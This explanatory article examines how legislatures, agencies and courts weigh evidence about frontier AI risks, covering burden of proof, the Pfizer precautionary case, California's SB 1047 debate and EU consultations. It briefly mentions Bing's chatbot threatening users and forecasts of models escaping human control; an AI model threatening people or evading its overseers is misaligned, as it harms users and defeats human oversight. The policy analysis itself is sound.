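# Evidentiary standards for AI risk claims in legislative and regulatory proceedings

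## What an evidentiary standard is, and who holds the evidence about AI

An evidentiary standard sets how strong the evidence for a claim must be before a decision-maker may act on it, or in practice will. Courts have the most elaborate standards, but every body that writes or enforces rules has one, even if it is unwritten. In the debate over advanced AI, the disputed claims are mostly about harm on a scale that has not happened yet, such as claims that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or could act against the instructions of the people running it. These claims are mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A handful of companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build these models and also produce most of the evidence. Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento have had to decide how far to rely on that evidence, and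 the British government set up a testing institute partly so that it would not have to depend on the companies' own claims.

### Burden and standard of proof

Lawyers distinguish the standard of proof from the burden of proof. The standard is how convincing the evidence must be for a claim to succeed. The burden is the duty to meet that standard, and the party who bears it loses if the evidence falls short. ICLR's *Burden and standard of proof*, a glossary entry from a publisher of English law reports, describes the standards for civil and criminal cases. A civil claimant must succeed on the balance of probabilities, unofficially the 51% test, while the prosecution in a criminal case must make the jury sure, unofficially the 99% test.

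Underwood (1977), in *The Thumb on the Scales of Justice*, described a burden as having a location (who loses) and a weight (how persuasive the evidence must be), but found the image of a party carrying a load misleading and preferred to think of a zone of cases too close to call. The standard sets the width of the zone, and the burden determines who wins inside it. On this view, it doesn't matter who brought the evidence. A regulator can therefore meet its burden with evidence from the opposing company, and in AI regulation it often has to.

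A hypothetical case shows how much these rules matter. A developer wants to release a model and has tested whether it helps untrained people with a laboratory procedure relevant to biological weapons. Forty volunteers use the model and forty use only a web search engine. Nine people in the model group complete the procedure, compared with five in the search group. The difference of ten percentage points is an estimate of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Because the groups are small, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 points below zero to about 26 above.

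Suppose the regulator may block a release only after showing, at that level of confidence, that the model raises the success rate. The interval includes zero, so the regulator fails and the developer may release the model. Now suppose the developer must show, at the same level, that the model raises the success rate by less than twenty points. The interval also includes twenty, so with the same test results the developer fails and may not release the model.

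Changing the standard of proof can have the same effect as moving the burden of proof. The burden could stay on the regulator, for example, but with only a balance of probabilities required. For someone who started with no view either way, nine against five puts the chance that the model helps at all at a little under 90%, which would be enough in a civil court but not in a criminal one. People on opposite sides of an AI bill can also cite the same table of results accurately, one side saying it does not show that the model is dangerous and the other that it does not show that the model is safe.

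Agencies sometimes write explicit rules for cases in which the evidence is evenly balanced. Under the US Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, claimants seeking certain benefits, including miners with black lung disease, won such cases. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). It held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general US statute on how agencies work, puts the burden of proof on whoever seeks an order, and that the department could not shift it.

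### Legislatures may act on any evidence

A legislature has no rules of admissibility. A committee can hear from a Turing Award winner, a trade association and a worried parent, give each whatever weight it likes, and vote without giving reasons. US courts accept this. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a legislative choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", and that anyone challenging the law must negate every conceivable basis for it. This lenient test covers ordinary economic regulation. Courts scrutinize laws that restrict or compel speech more closely, which could matter for laws that require AI companies to publish statements about risk.

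EU legislators have somewhat less freedom, because the EU's courts can annul a legislative act for a manifest error and the European Commission normally attaches an impact assessment to a major proposal, but they still have wide discretion. In both places the evidentiary standard for passing a law is political, since it is whatever a majority and, in California, a governor with a veto turn out to require. Observers can only infer the standard afterwards, from the evidence that members cite and the amendments they accept.

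### What US courts ask of an agency

Agencies have no such freedom, because they use powers that a legislature gave them and a company can challenge the result in court. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) sets out the two tests in the Administrative Procedure Act that bear on evidence. When an agency decides on the record of a formal hearing, its findings need "substantial evidence". For most other decisions, including ordinary rules issued after the agency publishes a draft and invites comments, the court asks whether the agency was "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under both tests, the judge reviews a decision the agency has already made and asks whether it could reasonably have decided that way, not whether it was right.

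Substantial evidence is a lower standard than its name suggests. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the US Supreme Court repeated its old definition of the term as more than a "mere scintilla" and enough that a reasonable mind might accept it as adequate. Michael Biestek had applied for disability benefits. A vocational expert under contract to the Social Security Administration testified that there were 240,000 bench-assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs, work the expert thought a person with Biestek's disabilities could do. The figures came partly from the expert's own market surveys, which the expert refused to hand over because they were in confidential client files. The Court held, six to three, that such testimony can still count as substantial evidence. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that handing over the data would be best practice, and that a refusal may be the deciding factor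 against a witness whose testimony already looks doubtful, but that no rule automatically excludes the testimony.

The parallel with AI is loose, because a benefits hearing is informal by design and the expert's job there was to be impartial, which nobody expects of a developer. Even so, *Biestek* suggests that an American agency could rely on a company's summary of a test without seeing the transcripts, and not lose in court for that reason alone.

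Under the "arbitrary or capricious" test, courts review an agency's reasoning. The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned car safety rules. An agency fails the test if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. Courts judge the agency only on the reasons it gave at the time. They also expect it to answer significant public comments. In 2024 the Supreme Court put an air-pollution rule on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not answered one such comment adequately. The Congressional Research Service notes that judges are sometimes especially deferential to predictions that rest on scientific or technical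 judgment, and a finding that a model poses a serious risk would be such a prediction. An agency that candidly explains thin evidence may well fare better in court than one that has strong evidence but leaves a gap in its reasoning.

These tests mostly constrain agencies that act. A court can compel an agency to do what a statute requires, but it will presume that it cannot review a decision not to bring an enforcement case. An agency that looks at weak evidence and does nothing will therefore seldom have to defend its reading of that evidence. Evidence also cannot make up for missing legal authority. Since 2024 courts have interpreted statutes without deferring to the agency, and on questions of great economic and political significance they require clear authorization from Congress. An agency trying to regulate frontier models under an old statute would face that obstacle before anyone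 considered the test results.

### The precautionary principle and its limit

Under the EU's precautionary principle, which has no direct counterpart in the US tests, authorities may protect people from a risk before scientists have established whether it is real. *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99), which the EU's Court of First Instance decided on 11 September 2002, shows how far that permission extends.

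In December 1998 the EU's Council of Ministers withdrew the authorization of four antibiotics as growth promoters in animal feed, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. The Council feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and that the resistance would pass to people. The science was unsettled, as Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle*. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin based on a veterinary laboratory's report, which conceded that there was no acute threat because Danish doctors were not yet using the related human medicines. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk in Denmark and thought the data did not justify the Danish ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could transfer. The committee replied that the study contained nothing new, but the Council still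 withdrew the authorization.

The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a case summary from the UN's environment programme (UNEP, 2002). It held that a risk assessment need not supply conclusive evidence that the risk is real or how serious the harm would be, but that a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture without scientific support. The institutions needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, from experts who met principles of excellence, independence and transparency. They could depart from their committee's opinion if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific level. How much risk society should accept was a political choice, which the judges would overturn only for a manifest error. Segnana agreed with this division of roles, since scientists have no mandate to decide what risks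 a society should run.

So even under the precautionary principle, the burden did not simply pass to the company. The Council had to point to sufficient scientific indications of a risk, which took more than worry but less than proof. Some AI claims would probably meet that standard better than others. An experiment in which people with a model outperform people without it would count as evidence, though indirect and incomplete, like the Danish rat study. A forecast that some future model will escape human control would be much closer to conjecture if it rested on argument alone, and an authority relying on it would want at least laboratory demonstrations of the behaviour.

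The court in *Pfizer* also considered who wrote the evidence. It refused to treat the analysis of a committee of national representatives as scientific advice because the committee was not independent and did not publish its analysis. An unpublished report by a developer would fall short for the same two reasons. But the court included Pfizer's own comments in the material that had informed the institutions well enough to act, so a company's submissions can be part of the record without being the independent assessment that the law requires.

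### Why developers hold most of the evidence

All these rules depend on somebody being able to present evidence to the decision-maker. For frontier models, that is usually the developer, for practical reasons that have little to do with secrecy itself.

An outside researcher typically sends text to a model over the internet and reads its replies. The researcher may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. The developer has the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, and can therefore switch off safeguards, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, or examine its internal activity. The developer also keeps the usage logs, which are the best record of how often people attempt something dangerous and how far they get. Privacy law and customer contracts give the company real grounds for not sharing these logs.

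Developers also test versions they have not released, and use some of them internally, so a regulator who wants to decide before release needs evidence about a product that hardly anyone outside the company has seen. A thorough trial of a model that works through long tasks by itself can take thousands of runs, which requires a lot of computing power, and few universities could afford to train a second frontier model to find out what caused a behaviour in the first. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, remove part of the developer's advantage in gathering evidence, but no single company then has the logs that show how people use the model.

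The burden of proof affects how a company uses this advantage. If the regulator must prove danger and only the company can run the test, the company may benefit from not testing thoroughly. Requiring the company to prove safety gives it a strong reason to test, but also a reason to choose tests that the model will pass.

A law can require evidence without first settling who must prove what. Underwood distinguishes the burden of persuasion from the burden of producing evidence, and notes that the law can place them on different parties. Similarly, an evidence-seeking rule makes companies produce or disclose information before anyone has decided how dangerous the product is. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models both contain such duties, and in the EU penalties now back them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that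 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, and that refusing a request for information is an offence in itself.

The evidence that reaches lawmakers depends on AI developers to very different degrees. Anyone can respond to a public consultation, and experts can issue warnings and forecasts without a company's help, although many of the best-informed experts work for one. Developers' own test results appear mainly in system cards, the documents that companies publish with a new model. Interpreting these results usually requires the company's safety framework, its written policy on which results trigger which safeguards. Government institutes and external evaluators run their own tests, but mostly with access granted by the developer, so their independence varies. Incident reports describe what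 went wrong in use and rely on the company's logs for anything the public did not witness. Scientific reviews written for policymakers combine these sources and have the same gaps. Regulators of drugs, pesticides, chemicals, aircraft, cars and nuclear plants have dealt with similar difficulties for decades, since they too work with evidence from the companies they regulate.

### Chronology of the EU, Californian and British proceedings

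| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act, without separate rules for general-purpose models. |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position, adding duties for "foundation models". |
| November 2023 | The UK government launches the AI Safety Institute. |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the Act, including a category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk: the most capable ones, which carry extra safety duties. |
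| February 2024 | State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California. |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force. California's legislature passes SB 1047. |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047. |
| January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53. |
| February 2025 | The AI Act's first prohibitions take effect. The UK renames its institute the AI Security Institute. |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply. |
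| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect in January 2026. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin. |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ninth prohibition, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, which lawmakers added later and which takes effect in December 2026. For frontier models, the important change came in August, when Brussels became the world's top AI regulator, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Until 2024, the Parliament and the Council could act on more or less whatever persuaded them. The Commission must now justify its decisions against particular companies, which can challenge them before the General Court, the court that decided *Pfizer* under an earlier name. In California, the attorney general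 enforces SB 53 by suing, and would ordinarily have to prove a violation to the civil standard. The British institute has no power to license a model or stop its release, so no legal standard governs how strong its findings must be.

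## Expert warnings and forecasts in the debate over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and to guard against any they found. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, roughly ten times as many as any model at the time, so nobody could yet have tested one. Legislators therefore had to extrapolate from smaller models or rely on the word of experts, and they mostly relied on experts. Committee staff write an analysis of each bill before its hearing, so the evidence members had is fairly easy to reconstruct.

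### What the bill asked developers to show

SB 1047 set its own evidentiary standard. Under the version that senators considered on 2 April 2024, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for that hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), this meant reasonably excluding the possibility of a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety. The hazards were very large, such as help with a biological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. The standard concerned marginal risk, since a capability counted only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model.

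Staff thought most developers would be unable to rule out such capabilities before training. Those developers could still train the model if they put safeguards in place and tested it afterwards, but they could not release it while an "unreasonable risk" remained.

Requiring developers to exclude a possibility is a demanding standard, and amendments weakened it twice. By 18 June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), developers had to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August the wording became "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. These changes settled what the law would require of developers, but not how much evidence of danger the Legislature wanted before imposing such duties.

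### What committee staff relied on

The Senate analysis runs to 38 pages, and its case for urgency rests almost entirely on statements by experts. The oldest is the Asilomar Principles, 23 aspirational principles that came from a 2017 meeting of AI researchers, economists and philosophers and that the Legislature endorsed in 2018. One of them describes the risks of AI as potentially catastrophic or existential. Staff then quoted at length from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The quoted passage is advice on managing risk. It describes AI risks as in many ways unique and as ranging from low to high in both probability and impact, but it contains no finding that any model could cause mass casualties.

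For catastrophic risk, staff turned to two open letters from 2023. One, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Elon Musk. The other, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

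On timing, staff quoted a March 2024 report by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre argued that AI advances faster than governments make policy, that nobody can predict well how a new model will perform at a specific task, and that models spread quickly once built. He concluded that waiting for concrete harm would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late". Staff agreed that although the future was unclear, "the need to respond to these potential harms now is evident". Scharre's argument explains why a legislature should act early if dangerous capabilities are coming, but it does little to show that they are coming. It would apply about as well to any technology that advances quickly and is hard to recall.

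Staff also used the open letters to rebut industry criticism. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, had written that the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction" about scenarios with "no basis in reality". Staff replied that this contradicted the "very clear public proclamations from industry leaders and leading academics", quoted the extinction sentence again, and added endorsements of the bill from Hinton and Bengio. This reply is a good answer to the claim that no serious person believes in the danger, but a weaker answer to the question of what the belief is based on.

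The independence of the evidence was also in question. The Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement, and its affiliated Action Fund co-sponsored the bill. Senate staff included both facts in their analysis but did not discuss the connection. Fortune (2024) reported that the center's money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to the effective altruism movement, and that its head, Dan Hendrycks, advised Musk's AI company. Hinton's opinion was still his own, but the most important item of evidence reached the committee through an advocate.

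The Assembly's privacy committee took up the bill on 18 June. Its staff opened with *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 open letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies. The employees listed risks as severe as human extinction, and wrote that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and only weak obligations to share what they knew. The employees had first-hand knowledge of how the companies treat information, but their warning about extinction was a judgment, and the paragraphs that staff reproduced contain no observation to support it. Staff still used the employees' words in their own conclusion, calling the amended bill a strong framework in the face of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction".

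Assembly staff copied the rest of the risk discussion from the Senate analysis, including the letters and the passage from Scharre, and explained that they preferred to focus on amendments. Both houses thus relied on one review of the evidence, which the first committee had written in the spring.

### Whether anyone cited a test

Neither analysis reports the result of a developer's test. Wiener came closest in the Senate analysis, stating without a reference that safety testing by developers and independent auditors suggested that current models lacked hazardous capabilities but showed "warning signs". Staff also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the US Senate in 2023 that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before release, and had asked outside experts to probe it on subjects that included weapons. The quoted testimony describes this procedure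 but not what the experts measured. The Center for AI Safety's letter of support quoted METR, a nonprofit that had tested early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as saying it was time to check more capable systems because it was "no longer obvious" that they would be unable to cause catastrophic harm.

Assembly staff asked whether GPT-4 could cause a critical harm and answered "Possible, but unlikely", without citing a source. They also acknowledged that models above the bill's threshold might be completely harmless.

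The staff's one quantitative argument concerned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model subject to the bill. Staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much fine-tuning. They compared the 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text) on which OpenAI had supposedly trained GPT-4 with OpenAI's advice to customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. On those figures, fine-tuning can alter a model with some 65 million times less text than its original training used. The point was reasonable, although a change in behaviour is not the same as a dangerous new ability. Because OpenAI had not published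 the amount of training text, staff took the 13 trillion figure from a leak posted on Twitter, which they admitted "may not be entirely reliable".

The hearings added little evidence about AI risk. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), a transcript of the April hearing, shows that hardly anyone there disputed that the danger existed, so nobody had to prove it. A witness for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cited Hinton, Bengio and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Opponents mostly argued that the bill was unworkable, and the witness for Chamber of Progress now granted that it raised "legitimate concerns". Senator Dave Min, who voted for the bill, doubted that California could hire people able to gauge such risks. Senator Roger Niello recommended watching *2001: A Space Odyssey*, said that the danger in it was real, and wondered what one state could achieve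 alone. The full Senate later passed the bill 32 to 1.

Assembly members pressed somewhat harder. Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting until the risks were known, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Wiener replied that legislators had waited on data privacy and social media and had come to regret it. A witness for another of the bill's sponsors had already conceded that these were risks "that current models do not pose but the next generation may".

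Chris Painter, METR's policy director, was there to answer technical questions, and METR took no position on the bill. Irwin asked what testing involved and how long it took. Painter estimated that it would take fewer than ten weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million, a single-digit percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run. No member asked what METR's tests had found.

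### What expert agreement can prove

The Legislature was entitled to act on evidence of this kind. Under the *Beach Communications* decision, even rational speculation would have been enough for an ordinary economic regulation. How persuasive the expert statements should have been is a separate question that depends partly on what the experts signed. The extinction sentence is about priorities and gives no probability. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50% could sign it in good conscience, so a legislator cannot tell from the signatures whether catastrophe is more likely than not. The signatures do suggest that many well-informed people consider the risk too large to ignore, and for a harm of that size, even a small probability may be reason enough to require some tests.

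The length of the list matters less than it seems to. Experts who read the same papers and talk to one another tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n forecasters all have the same spread, and any two of them have a correlation of r, the average of their forecasts is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure for AI, but at any substantial correlation the hundredth name adds almost nothing. An open letter also has no column for people who read it and declined to sign.

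It also matters what the signatories are experts in. Hinton and Bengio know as much as anyone about how neural networks learn, but judging whether a terrorist with a chatbot could grow and release a pathogen also takes expertise in microbiology and terrorism. The same caution applies to scientists who opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce reported that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill's restrictions would be a "death knell" for academic AI built on openly released models (CalChamber, 2024). Li knew what students need from such models, but her forecast also depended on how companies would respond to a liability rule.

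The hardest problem is the lack of feedback. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. *AI Snake Oil*, by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, concludes that estimates of the probability are not meaningful. If that is right, a confident estimate of nearly zero is no more meaningful than a confident estimate of 20%. Expert agreement cannot establish a frequency for something that has never happened, but experts can identify observable intermediate steps, such as whether the next model helps novices in a laboratory more than the last one did. A warning that includes such a prediction gains or loses support within a year or two, but few of the warnings in the SB 1047 analyses included one.

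### Lofgren's objection and Wiener's reply

The most direct criticism of the evidence came late in the process, on 7 August 2024, when Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She contrasted these "hypothetical" risks with discrimination and misinformation, for which she saw ample evidence. She also objected that developers did not yet have standardised evaluations to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm, and concluded that much of the bill lacked "a sound evidentiary basis".

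For the remark about scientific evidence, Lofgren cited a paper by Kapoor and colleagues on openly released models. The paper found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of such models in areas like bioweapons and cyberattacks. Lofgren's sentence can easily be read to mean that researchers had looked for a danger and failed to find it, rather than that too little research had been done. Likewise, if evaluations are too immature to confirm that a model is dangerous, they also cannot confirm that it is safe. Whether that counts for or against a bill depends on who bears the burden of proof, and Lofgren assumed that the bill's supporters did.

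Supporters also wrote letters. On the same day, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that they were deeply concerned about the next generation of AI, and called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

Wiener answered Lofgren four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), which has better evidence than either staff analysis. Wiener cited press reports that specialists had found current models close to a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons, including one tester's remark that the tools had gone in a year from "absolute crap" to "quite good". Wiener also cited a prediction by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. OpenAI's system card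 for GPT-4 and US Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both describe work with outside specialists on weapons risks. Wiener cited these two documents only to show that the companies had identified such weapons as a potential threat, and gave none of the findings. On the immaturity of testing, Wiener replied that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never legislate.

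Eight California members of Congress, including Lofgren, raised the objection with Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August. They wrote that methods for understanding and regulating AI were still in their infancy, and that the bill focused on the most extreme harms at the expense of problems like deepfakes (San Francisco Chronicle, 2024). After a round of amendments, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, wrote to the Assembly's speaker that there was still "a lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They objected to the bill's restrictions but welcomed its protection for whistleblowers and its new public reporting requirements, which they expected to shed light on the "true risks" of frontier systems.

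### The companies' forecasts and the veto

Companies argued mainly about the bill's cost. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI, told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in AI. OpenAI opposed the bill later in August, arguing mainly that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic, which had asked for changes and got many of them, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain of this.

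These were also forecasts, and nobody held them to the standard Lofgren wanted for forecasts of catastrophe. Lofgren cited only Meta's decision not to release some of its models in Europe as evidence that companies might keep products out of California. Wiener argued that they would stay, citing similar predictions about the state's privacy law that had not come true. Economic harm from regulation at least has precedents to study, but little such research reached the Legislature.

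Newsom vetoed the bill in September, calling in his veto message for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of their use, and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. That warning may well be right, but it was also a prediction about future models without supporting data, which is what critics had disliked in the bill. Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data", according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). The Legislature had in effect accepted expert concern as enough to justify a duty to test. Newsom wanted more evidence, but neither he nor Lofgren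 specified a finding that would have been sufficient.

### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

Researchers were also debating how much evidence AI policy in general should require. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors, including Li and Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They proposed research on the marginal risk of AI for each route to harm, and a blueprint that matches policies to conditions in society.

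Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that such a standard can stop the evidence from ever appearing. Companies disclose selectively. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Companies also have legal reasons to avoid learning too much about flaws in their products. The paper quotes a legal website's warning to firms that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later sway a jury against them. A legislature that waits for proof may therefore wait a long time, because the companies best placed to find it have reasons not to record it.

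They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's defence in the 1960s. The comparison shows how an industry can exploit a high standard of evidence, but it makes the case for AI regulation look stronger than it is, because by 1965 large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer and the industry was disputing existing results. The ozone layer, an example they take from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, is a closer parallel. Scientists predicted damage to it before anyone had detected any, and the prediction prompted people to look.

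The main contribution of Casper and colleagues is a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information. They list 15 evidence-seeking goals for process regulation, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Under their definitions, the main duties in the June 2024 version of SB 1047 divide roughly as follows.

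| Duty in SB 1047 | Kind of rule | Information it would have produced |
|---|---|---|
| File a safety protocol with the state | Process | Planned tests, and the conditions for a shutdown |
| Assess the model before using or releasing it | Process | Findings on the risk of critical harm |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Process | A record of failures and thefts |
| Do not retaliate against whistleblowers | Process | What employees know |
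| Be able to shut the model down | Mixed | Little, unless the developer must document the procedure |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Substantive | None directly |

Seen this way, the bill's sponsors and critics were closer in 2024 than they appeared in their letters. Lofgren's complaint about evidence applies most strongly to the last row, and she and Eshoo said they supported some of the others. The two sides were arguing over a package, and a single evidentiary standard for all of it was bound to be too high for some parts or too low for others.

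Process rules still need some evidence, because a legislature has to decide which models are worth examining and somebody has to pay for the tests. Casper and colleagues call the cost of registering a few models unnecessarily "practically negligible", which is plausible for registration but less so for a full risk assessment. Painter estimates the cost at up to a few million dollars, which would be tolerable for a company that has just spent $100 million on training but a serious burden for a much smaller one. Casper and colleagues also respond to the objection that disclosure is the first step towards heavier regulation. They reply that if lawmakers go further because of new information, evidence-based policy is working as intended. That is a strong reply, provided that lawmakers read the information carefully and do not treat every alarming test result as proof of danger.

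Casper and colleagues also accused their opponents of hiding interests. Five of the seventeen authors, they wrote, had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies: one was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded firms such as Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs, which is Li's company. The only answer Casper and colleagues record is a note added to the article in October 2024, which acknowledges that several authors have "unlisted affiliations" and describes the views as personal, but does not name the companies. The complaint about disclosure is fair, since a legislator who saw only university names could not judge how far to discount the advice. But the ties have no bearing on whether the argument is correct, and twelve of the authors are not accused of anything. A legislator who applied the same rule to everyone would also have wanted to know who funded the Center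 for AI Safety.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in July 2025, Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Casper and colleagues had asked for most of this. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, co-led by Li, took a similar position in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The remaining disagreement is over how much proof a substantive rule needs, which California has so far avoided deciding. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it does not forbid developers to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

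## Consultations and public comments: whose evidence reaches rule-makers

In Sacramento, committee staff chose the evidence legislators saw. The European Commission and US federal agencies often begin by asking the public for evidence, through a questionnaire or a request for written comments. Anyone may reply, and companies, universities and campaign groups send long replies. These are good evidence of what organisations want from a law, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is.

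### The consultation on the 2020 White Paper

The EU AI Act grew out of a White Paper, a discussion document the Commission published in February 2020 with an online survey. The survey asked about support for AI in Europe, options for regulation, and safety and liability, according to the European Commission. It closed on 14 June with answers from 1,216 people and organisations in 49 countries. The Commission usually gives a total of more than 1,250. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), a notice from an electronics industry association, suggests the totals differ because the larger one includes position papers sent separately from the survey.

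In *Of Hypothesis and Facts* (*European Journal of Law Reform*, 2022), Grozdanovski and De Cooman compared the survey answers with the law the Commission later proposed. Of the 60 questions, 42 came with ready-made answers, and three of those bear most directly on the design of the Act.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does AI need new legislation? | Yes, 38%; current law may have gaps, 29%; current law is enough, 3% |
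| Should compulsory rules cover only high-risk AI? | Yes, 38%; no, 27%; other opinion, 18% |
| Do you agree with the White Paper's definition of high risk? | Yes, 22%; no, 5%; no answer, 63% |

Respondents could also name the uses of AI that worried them most, and their answers included autonomous weapons, remote biometric identification, self-driving vehicles, recruitment tools, predictive policing and political disinformation. These answers are opinions, but that does not disqualify them under the Commission's policy. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)219* (2021) lists opinions as qualitative data, alongside statistics and measurements. However, an opinion about which uses are worrying is weak evidence of how often they cause harm.

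Industry is usually the largest group of respondents to these consultations. In July 2020 the Commission published an outline of its policy options, called an inception impact assessment, and received 131 comments. By Grozdanovski and De Cooman's count, 54 came from business associations and 31 from companies, together nearly two thirds of the total. Universities and research institutes sent seven, and individual citizens sent another seven. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) analysed a consultation held after the Act became law, on its prohibitions and its definition of an AI system. It found that industry made up more than 47% of respondents and ordinary citizens under 6%, and warned that the people most affected by AI may have been underrepresented.

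### Whether the proposal followed the replies

Grozdanovski and De Cooman conclude that the Commission used the consultation to confirm a policy it had already chosen. They find three features of the proposal that the replies did not support. The Commission chose a single law for all sectors, although the written answers leaned towards separate rules for each sector. It kept the White Paper's idea of high risk, which only 22% of respondents had agreed with. And it sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, without showing that the danger rises in four steps.

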